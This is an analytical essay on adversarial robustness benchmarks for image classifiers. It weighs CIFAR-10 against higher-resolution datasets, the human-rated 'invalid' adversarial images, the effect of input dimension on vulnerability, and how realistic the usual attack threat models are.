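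A gap of 5.9 points sounds modest, but the top robust model makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on clean images as the best ordinary model (6.4% against 0.5%). Whether that is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share $q$ of the images are under attack, the ordinary model fails on all of those, and every mistake does the same harm. The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall if

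$$75.28\,q > 5.9\,(1-q),$$

that is, if more than about 7% of the images are under attack. If the attacker's chosen mistakes do more harm than random ones, the robust model pays off at a lower share.

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, trails the best ordinary model by 4.27 points in clean accuracy, the smallest gap in the track. Under the easier L2 budget of 0.5, the top model is 95.51% accurate on clean images and 87.28% accurate under attack.

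### Differences between classes

An average over ten classes can also hide large differences between them. Han Xu and colleagues, in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), measured the accuracy of a small adversarially trained network on each class. It was 93% accurate on clean images of automobiles and 67% accurate on them under a PGD attack. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%.

Each class has only 1,000 test images, but chance can't explain a 50-point gap. Cats look more like other animals, especially dogs, than automobiles look like anything except trucks. Krizhevsky's early classifiers already had trouble with cats. The network is much weaker than today's best, so the gap has probably changed, but the main leaderboard score doesn't show by how much. An attacker who can choose the picture will choose a cat, and a user whose system depends on one class needs the figure for that class.

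### The images that fool both models and people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error came from a flaw in the attack. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows. If it is large enough to do so, some altered images no longer belong to their original class, and a model that gives them the original label is no longer right in any useful sense. The researchers call these images invalid adversarial data.

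To look for images that no longer show their class, the researchers saved the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of them sorted the altered versions into the ten classes and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They did the same for the originals. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the altered images.

The three people correctly classified about 64% of the altered images on average. Their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals, and each person's dropped by at least 21%. GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues then assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images the model had got right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% over the whole test set.

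They counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters saw the same wrong class as the model. For example, one altered photograph of a horse looked convincingly like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

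| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Model's correct images plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues also report that roughly 10% of altered images no longer fit their label, but that figure comes from the average person's error rate over the whole set, so the two percentages measure different things.

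### How far to trust the 727

Three raters are very few compared with the roughly 51 judgments Peterson and colleagues had for each unaltered CIFAR-10 image. The web page also showed each altered image just before its original, so the raters could learn over time what the attack tends to do. That practice would make them better than a newcomer at recognizing the class of an altered image, which would lower the count of invalid images. The raters also belonged to the team testing the idea, and knowing the hypothesis could have raised the count.

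Some images can pass the validity rule through lucky guesses. If an image showed nothing recognisable and all four raters guessed at random among the ten classes, at least two would pick the original label about 5% of the time. If they could tell it was an animal and guessed among the six animal classes, the chance would be about 13%.

Some of the 2,629 images were probably never altered, because the model misclassified 632 of them before any attack and AutoAttack normally does not alter such images. If so, the drop in people's accuracy would come entirely from the other 1,997 images, and would be about a third on those instead of a quarter. Some of the 727 "invalid" images would also be ordinary photographs that are unclear or have a wrong label.

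The human figure of 90.46% is an upper estimate, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. People misread some small photographs even without an attack. If they misread 5% of the 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 86.8%. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau of 90% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because either number could easily be three points lower.

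It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted a network. An attack designed to confuse people would presumably find more changes that do so. The comparison therefore overstates human robustness, just as a transfer attack overstates the robustness of the model it is tested on.

The corrected score of 79.49% assumes that the attack could fool the model on the 727 removed images only by making their class unclear. But AutoAttack stops at the first change that works, and a smaller change might have fooled the model while leaving the class clear. The model's accuracy against valid changes would still be 73.71% if such a change existed for all 727 images, and 80.98% if it existed for none, since all 727 would then count as correct. Searching for the smallest successful change to each of these images, then having people judge the results, would narrow the range.

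The study also checked only the model's failures. Among the 7,371 successes, there may be images that the attack changed so much that people no longer recognize the original class, though the model still predicts it. If there were 500 such images, removing them as well would lower the score from 79.49% to 78.3%.

Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that 8/255 doesn't always preserve the class, and it would be even if the count were off by a few hundred images. But the figure of 727 comes from attacks on one model, so subtracting it from every entry on the leaderboard would be a mistake. An attack on an undefended network usually produces a faint grain that people ignore, while an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that people are easier to fool with images built against robust networks. Invalid images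 should therefore be rarer in attacks on the 44% model of 2017 and may be more common in attacks on future models.

### When the right answer is to change the label

Standard scoring counts a model as robust if it keeps the original label, whatever the altered image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit, while the models kept the original label. Some of those models came with a correct mathematical proof that their answer couldn't change within the perturbation budget, which guaranteed a wrong answer for these images.

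They found that training against ordinary adversarial examples makes this failure more common, since it teaches a model to ignore changes that matter. Their experiments used MNIST, where budgets are much larger than 8/255, so the size of the effect may not carry over to CIFAR-10, though the mechanism could. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training image of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in adversarial training, but that the network must still learn to call a horse.

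These altered images limit the score that a sensible classifier should get. If people no longer see the original class in 727 of the 10,000 images, a classifier that agreed with people on every image could score at most 92.73%. A model that scored 99% would have to disagree with people on hundreds of the images.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured a wide separation between classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). This seems to be evidence against the idea that a permitted change can leave an image no longer showing its class, since no change within 8/255 can turn a horse in the training set into a dog in the training set.

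But the altered picture only has to look like a dog, not match a dog already in CIFAR-10. The dataset contains 6,000 of the countless 32-by-32 pictures that people would call dogs, so a horse photograph may be far from all of them and still be close to a dog picture outside the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images are pictures of this kind. Each is within 8/255 of a photograph from one class, but most of the raters thought it looked like another class.

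The two findings are compatible. If the test images are as well separated as the training images, a classifier that had memorised the test images could get a perfect score on the benchmark, even though it would label the image that looks convincingly like a dog as a horse.

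## What 32-by-32 images cannot show

A system that classifies real photographs differs from a CIFAR-10 network in at least four ways. Its images contain more numbers and show finer detail, it usually has more than ten classes to choose from, and a camera or software processes the picture before the network receives it. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in the first three ways at once, so researchers need other comparisons to find out which difference matters.

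| Comparison | Input values | Visible detail | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and the same images enlarged by copying pixels | more | same | same |
| One set of photographs saved at two resolutions | more | more | same |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | same | same | more |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | more | more | more |

None of these comparisons involves a camera or an upload service, so the effect of processing needs tests of its own.

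### Do more input values make a network easier to fool?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial examples work because thousands of tiny aligned changes add up, which suggests that larger images should be easier to attack. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues worked out how fast vulnerability should grow with image size.

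Take a single unit that multiplies each of $d$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. Training usually starts from random weights with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the unit's output on the same scale for any $d$. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ moves every value in the direction of its weight's sign, so the output shifts by about

$$d\times\varepsilon\times\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

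Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation shifts the model's output by only about $\varepsilon$, because most of the changes cancel out. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so an adversarial perturbation with the same budget should shift the output $\sqrt{49}=7$ times as far.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this rate holds for many kinds of deep network before training. To test whether it still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, then trained a separate network for each size and each strength of adversarial training. Clean accuracy was the same at every size. The vulnerability of ordinarily trained networks grew roughly with $\sqrt d$. Adversarial training weakened this effect, and with enough of it vulnerability no longer depended on image size, but by then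 clean accuracy had started to fall.

The attacks in this experiment had a budget of 0.08% of the colour range, or about a fifth of one step out of 255. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is nearly forty times as large. The result is therefore good evidence about how steep the loss is right next to an image, but weaker evidence about how networks behave under a standard attack.

### How spread out the images are

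Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked how robust any classifier could be. They started from the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies near its surface. Cutting a margin of 0.01 off each side of a unit square leaves 96% of its area. Doing the same to a unit cube with 3,072 dimensions leaves only $0.98^{3072}$, or about $10^{-27}$, of its volume.

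They used a more careful version of this idea to bound the share of a class's images that a classifier either gets wrong already or gets wrong after a change of L2 length at most $\varepsilon$. If the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images to that class, the share is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here $U$ measures how tightly the class's images bunch together, and is 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible images, most of which look like static. With $U=1$ and the usual L2 budget of 0.5, at least 85% of the images are vulnerable, whatever the classifier. But the formula's lower bound falls to zero when $U$ reaches about 7, and photographs are far more tightly bunched than that. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the bound is below zero even with $U=1$.

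The theorem therefore depends on how $U$ changes as images grow. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. They proved that fooling the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits takes an L2 change exactly $b$ times as large. The digits' L2 norms also grow by a factor of $b$, so the required change stays the same relative to the image. Ordinarily trained networks were still much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks withstood changes about twice as large each time the digits doubled in width, as the theorem predicts.

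Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. Both have ten classes and almost the same number of input values (3,072 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, though the effect of variety is hard to separate from that of other differences, such as MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels, which let a network ignore small changes. Still, the comparison rules out the number of input values as the main reason CIFAR-10 is harder to defend than MNIST.

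Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object to explanations that attribute adversarial examples to the data. Neighbouring pixels are more alike in a sharper photograph, so images cluster more tightly as resolution rises, and they argue that this should help a classifier. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection to the geometric argument, arguing that if natural images sit in the middle of their class's region, it doesn't matter that most of the region's volume is near the edge.

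The two groups disagree about the cause, but they got similar results when they enlarged images. Copying pixels makes an ordinarily trained network more fragile, and adversarial training can remove most or all of the difference. Neither experiment adds detail, so neither shows what happens with sharper photographs.

### The same photographs at four resolutions

Experiments from June 2026 come closer to that question. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets:

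- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 computer-generated pictures, and the task is to say which of ten image generators made each one.

For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs in four ways: without a defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step, and with adversarial training. That makes 192 networks, each trained on images of only one size. The attack was a form of PGD that searched for the smallest L2 change that fooled the network.

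They measure the change to an image by its mean squared error, the average squared change over all the colour values. For each network, they report the level at which the attack succeeds on 90% of the images the network classified correctly before the attack. For the most robust network at each size, this level fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels. They conclude that larger images are easier to attack.

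The square root of the mean squared error gives a typical change per value. Multiplying the mean squared error by the number of values before taking the root gives the L2 length. The table shows both measures for the most robust networks.

| Dataset | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 (64 → 400 pixels) | L2 length of the change (64 → 400 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
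| Food-30 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

As images get larger, a successful attack requires a smaller change per value but a greater total L2 length. Testing these networks with one fixed L2 budget, such as CIFAR-10's 0.5, could therefore lead to the conclusion that larger images are safer. The change per value is a better guide to how visible an attack is, and by that measure larger images are more vulnerable.

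The measurements also fall between the two theories' predictions. If extra pixels made no difference, as for the best possible classifier of enlarged digits, the change per value would be the same for images 64 and 400 pixels wide. If vulnerability grew with $\sqrt d$, the change per value would shrink by a factor of 6.25, the ratio of the widths. The measured change shrank by a factor of 3.9 for VegSeed, 2.4 for Food-30 and 4.8 for ResynthDB.

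Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether the geometric theory applies to their images. They fitted a box around each class, lined up with the directions in which its images vary most, and calculated the box's volume. For an average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels, the volume was about $e^{-0.80\times3072}$, which means that $U$ is at least $e^{2458}$. The guarantee had already run out at 7. They needed tens of thousands of altered copies of the photographs to make this calculation, so the figure is rough, but no plausible error would close a gap of that size. (They also corrected a slip in the exponent of the published bound, and the formula above includes the correction.)

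The theory therefore can't explain the trend, and the experiments leave several other explanations open. All the convolutional networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are usually 224 pixels wide, which could have hurt or helped the 64-pixel versions. The adversarial training was probably weak, because it stopped altering each image as soon as the network made a mistake, and in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments only strong adversarial training removed the effect of size. The smallest images in the attack experiments were four times the area of a CIFAR-10 image, so we can only guess whether the trend continues down to 32 pixels.

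An earlier test seems to contradict the trend. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged ImageNet classes into 12 broad ones, with about 80,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, and compared the full-size images with shrunken copies. With adversarial training, the full-size images allowed a much better balance between accuracy and vulnerability. The two results may be compatible, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks with larger images start out more accurate and can stay ahead under very small changes, but fall behind as the changes grow. If the 12-class test used changes as small as those applied to the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, it would have covered only the range where detail helps.

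Small images may also exaggerate how hard targeted attacks are. On 64-pixel VegSeed images, forcing a particular wrong answer took 3.8 times as much mean squared error as forcing any wrong answer, averaged over the target classes. At 400 pixels it took 2.3 times as much. The ratio also fell on Food-30, from 3.6 to 2.6, but on ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels and then rose to 3.9.

### Do rankings carry over to ImageNet?

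Even if scores change with the dataset, CIFAR-10 would still be useful for choosing between methods if they ranked in the same order on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues ran the same nine transfer attacks on both datasets, so their results can be used to check this. The table ranks the attacks by the average error they caused. Attacks on undefended targets used undefended substitutes, and attacks on defended targets used the substitute with median robustness.

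| Attack | Undefended, CIFAR-10 | Undefended, ImageNet | Defended, CIFAR-10 | Defended, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AutoAttack | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Admix | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PGN | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OPS | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| VNI-FGSM | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| CDTP | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| BIA | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| SSAH | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

On defended models, the nine attacks rank almost identically on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On undefended models the correlation is only 0.47, partly because the four best attacks on CIFAR-10 all cause 95% to 99% error, so small differences decide their order. On ImageNet the same four cause 51% to 71% error. A CIFAR-10 comparison of attacks is therefore more likely to hold on ImageNet if the models are defended, though nine attacks are a small sample.

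Results for L1 attacks suggest that the network's design can matter more than the dataset in how attacks rank. In Shirian and colleagues' tests on undefended networks without a cap, APGD was the best of three attacks on both CIFAR-10 networks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it came second with 89.0%, just behind FMN's 89.7%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it came last with 63.5%, compared with 76.0% for FMN. If the dataset were the main reason, APGD should have fallen about as far behind on the ResNet-50.

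There is less direct evidence about defences, because few papers train the same defences on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MeanSparse added more than 1.5 points to the best CIFAR-10 score but less than 0.1 points on ImageNet. Wang describes an older method, DeepNCM, which assigns an image to the class whose average features are nearest, a rule that tends to resist small changes. Its accuracy already dropped severely on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but more classes. The averages of a hundred classes lie closer together, and a rule that is insensitive to small changes in an image's features is also insensitive to small differences between classes. Wang's own version borrows from an ordinary classifier to avoid this problem, and it improved robust models on ImageNet.

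Practical advice can also depend on the dataset. Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice between a defended and an undefended model as a game in which the attacker chooses which kind of substitute model to use. In their analysis, the defender should always use the defended model on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet should use the undefended model about 12% of the time so that the attacker can't predict which one it faces.

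When the attacker uses VNI-FGSM with a defended substitute, a defended CIFAR-10 model makes slightly fewer errors than an undefended one (29.5% versus 29.8%). On ImageNet, the defended model makes more errors (36.4% versus 34.8%). This difference between the datasets is real but has little practical effect, since keeping the choice of model secret would lower the ImageNet defender's error rate by only 0.18 points.

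### The case against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10

Peter Lorenz and colleagues made the most direct case that the standard benchmark is misleading, in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* They argued that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so much that a simple program can detect the changes, and that detection gets easier as images get larger.

The detector uses a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. A standard classification method then learns which mixtures of patterns are typical of attacked images. An attack's score against this detector is its success rate multiplied by the share of its images that the detector misses. If an attack fools the network on every image and the detector misses 7% of them, the score is 7%.

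The table shows the results for undefended networks, using the version of the detector that looks only at the images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | ImageNet shrunk to 32 pixels | ImageNet shrunk to 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |

The detector caught every AutoAttack image on CIFAR-10 but did little better than chance against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. On a dataset of celebrity faces, AutoAttack became easier to detect at higher resolutions. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack overstates the danger from attacks in practice.

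The conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. AutoAttack wasn't designed to evade the detector, and the main experiments don't include an attack that was. Tramèr and colleagues had already completely defeated one CIFAR-10 detector with an attack designed for it. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published scores also imply that this detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the clean CIFAR-10 images.

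Lorenz and colleagues also say that AutoAttack changes images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", even at smaller budgets. But detecting a change with a program doesn't show that the picture now looks like something else. A Fourier transform can reveal a faint grain that a person can't see. Tests with human raters are better evidence, and they found unclear images mainly by attacking a very robust network, while Lorenz and colleagues attacked undefended ones.

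Croce and colleagues' RobustBench paper predates this criticism, but it describes a narrower aim than the one Lorenz and colleagues attack. The leaderboard is supposed to measure a model's robustness within a stated budget as accurately as a reasonable amount of computation allows. Adding a detector leaves the model's own robustness unchanged but creates a new system, which has to be tested with an attack that takes the detector into account.

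*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, cites this criticism as one reason for using FGSM and PGD as its main tests instead of AutoAttack. The other reason is that AutoAttack left nearly all the ordinary models below 10% accuracy, which was too low to distinguish them. A smaller perturbation budget would also have solved that problem while keeping AutoAttack's stronger search.

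The same attack at the same budget is easier to detect in a larger image, so a detection rate measured on 32-by-32 images shouldn't be quoted for larger photographs. The experiments don't test whether the ranking of defended models changes with resolution.

### Between the camera and the classifier

On CIFAR-10, the attacker usually feeds 3,072 numbers directly to the network. In a deployed system, software may crop, resize and compress the picture first, and each step can weaken an attack. Suppose a program halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If an attack changes the four values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, the average stays the same and the attack has no effect. An attacker who knows about the averaging can change all four by +8 instead, which also raises the average by 8.

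Processing therefore stops careless attacks more reliably than careful ones. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments, JPEG compression gave Food-30 networks little protection. For a ResNet-50 with 64-pixel images, it multiplied the mean squared error that attacks needed for a 90% success rate by 1.4, compared with 23 for adversarial training. At 400 pixels, the network with compression was slightly easier to fool than the undefended one. Compression helped some of the ResynthDB networks more, so its effect depends on the task.

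One of the four designs in the same experiments always resized its input to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network received the same number of values at every resolution. Without a defence, fooling its VegSeed version still took only a tenth as much mean squared error at 400 pixels as at 64, so the number of values entering the network can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that changes to a 64-pixel image become blurry when the image is enlarged, while changes to a 400-pixel image can include fine patterns. If so, fine detail helps the attacker as well as the classifier, and CIFAR-10 images have too few pixels to show this.

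Attacks on physical objects must also work when the attacker can't control the distance, the angle or the light. A test on fixed image files doesn't measure whether they do, whatever the resolution.

### Who would attack this way?

The usual CIFAR-10 rules limit how much the attacker can change each pixel and don't allow a different photograph. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies such rules as a security problem should give at least one convincing real-world example that fits them. Such examples are hard to find for CIFAR-10. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter could crop it, add a border or choose a different picture, and has no reason to keep every pixel value within 8/255 of the original.

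*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and notes that attackers have other methods. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their models' weights, and think query limits can stop most black-box attacks. They regard transfer attacks as the most realistic threat. Even their transfer tests favor the attacker, since on CIFAR-10 the substitute and target models were trained on the same public photographs.

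Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues summed up the practical objection in 2022 as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), their work with industry practitioners found no attacker who had used gradients to build a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection, and says that the most practical attacks there are simple blind changes that need no knowledge of the model.

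This evidence is limited because successful attackers rarely publish their methods, so a lack of known cases doesn't prove that there are none. Two of these papers are also about network traffic, which an attacker can't adjust as freely as the pixels of an image file because the traffic still has to work. Attackers may also have avoided gradients because simpler methods worked, and they could start using them if those methods stop working or gradient attacks become easier to write. In early 2025, the language-model agents in AutoAdvExBench were already writing successful gradient attacks against some published defences.

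The usual reply is that CIFAR-10 is a minimum test and was never meant to simulate crime. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide gives reasons to study the worst case even without a particular attacker in mind, such as finding rare failures that random testing would miss. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems like small perturbations, and that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise defend CIFAR-10 as a simple problem that is still unsolved.

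The reply is a convincing reason to keep working on the problem, but the case for requiring a defence to pass a CIFAR-10 test before anyone uses it is weaker. A defence that fails against a white-box attack might still stop every attacker who lacks the model's weights. A method that fails on blurry 32-by-32 images might do better on sharper ones, as adversarial training did in the 12-class ImageNet test. Failure on CIFAR-10 is therefore good evidence against a general claim of robustness, but weaker evidence against a claim about one system with a known kind of attacker.

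### What other datasets would add

The next table compares some alternatives. Its estimates of computation use the same method as the earlier comparison with ImageNet, so they probably overstate how much computation large images need. One ordinary pass through CIFAR-10's training images counts as 1.

| Dataset | Pixels per side | Classes | Relative computation | What it adds to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
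| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 1 | More classes |
| Food-30 | 64 | 30 | 1 | Some detail, and larger versions of the same images |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 | 200 | 8 | Some detail and more classes |
| ImageNet shrunk to 32 pixels | 32 | 1,000 | 26 | Many more classes and images |
| Food-30 | 400 | 30 | 38 | Much more detail |
| 12-class ImageNet subset | 256 | 12 | 100 | Much more detail with few classes |
| ImageNet shrunk to 64 pixels | 64 | 1,000 | 100 | Some detail, many more classes and images |
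| ImageNet | 224 | 1,000 | 1,250 | Much more detail, many more classes and images |

CIFAR-100 is the easiest addition, because researchers can usually reuse their CIFAR-10 code unchanged. Testing on it would have exposed the weakness in DeepNCM. But each class has only a tenth as many training images, so a drop in robustness could come from having fewer examples per class, more classes, or both.

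Tiny ImageNet is a popular compromise that takes about eight times as much computation as CIFAR-10. Its images are still small, and it differs from CIFAR-10 in both resolution and classes, so it is better for checking whether a method works on another dataset than for finding out why it fails. Versions of a single dataset shrunk to different sizes are better for finding the reason, because the classes and photographs stay the same while the resolution changes. The full ImageNet takes a lot of computation even when shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, because it keeps all the training images.

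A subset with few classes and large images seems the most efficient way to study detail. Food-30 at 400 pixels needs about 3% of the computation of full ImageNet, and the same photographs at 64 pixels need no more computation than CIFAR-10. But Food-30 has only 400 training photographs per class, compared with CIFAR-10's 5,000, and adversarial training overfits badly when images are scarce. Its test set has 1,500 images, so a robust accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

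Full ImageNet remains the strongest test of a claim about photographs in general. The computation it requires is mainly a problem for researchers developing new adversarial training methods, who have to train their own models. Researchers with a new attack can test it on the defended ImageNet models that RobustBench already lists.
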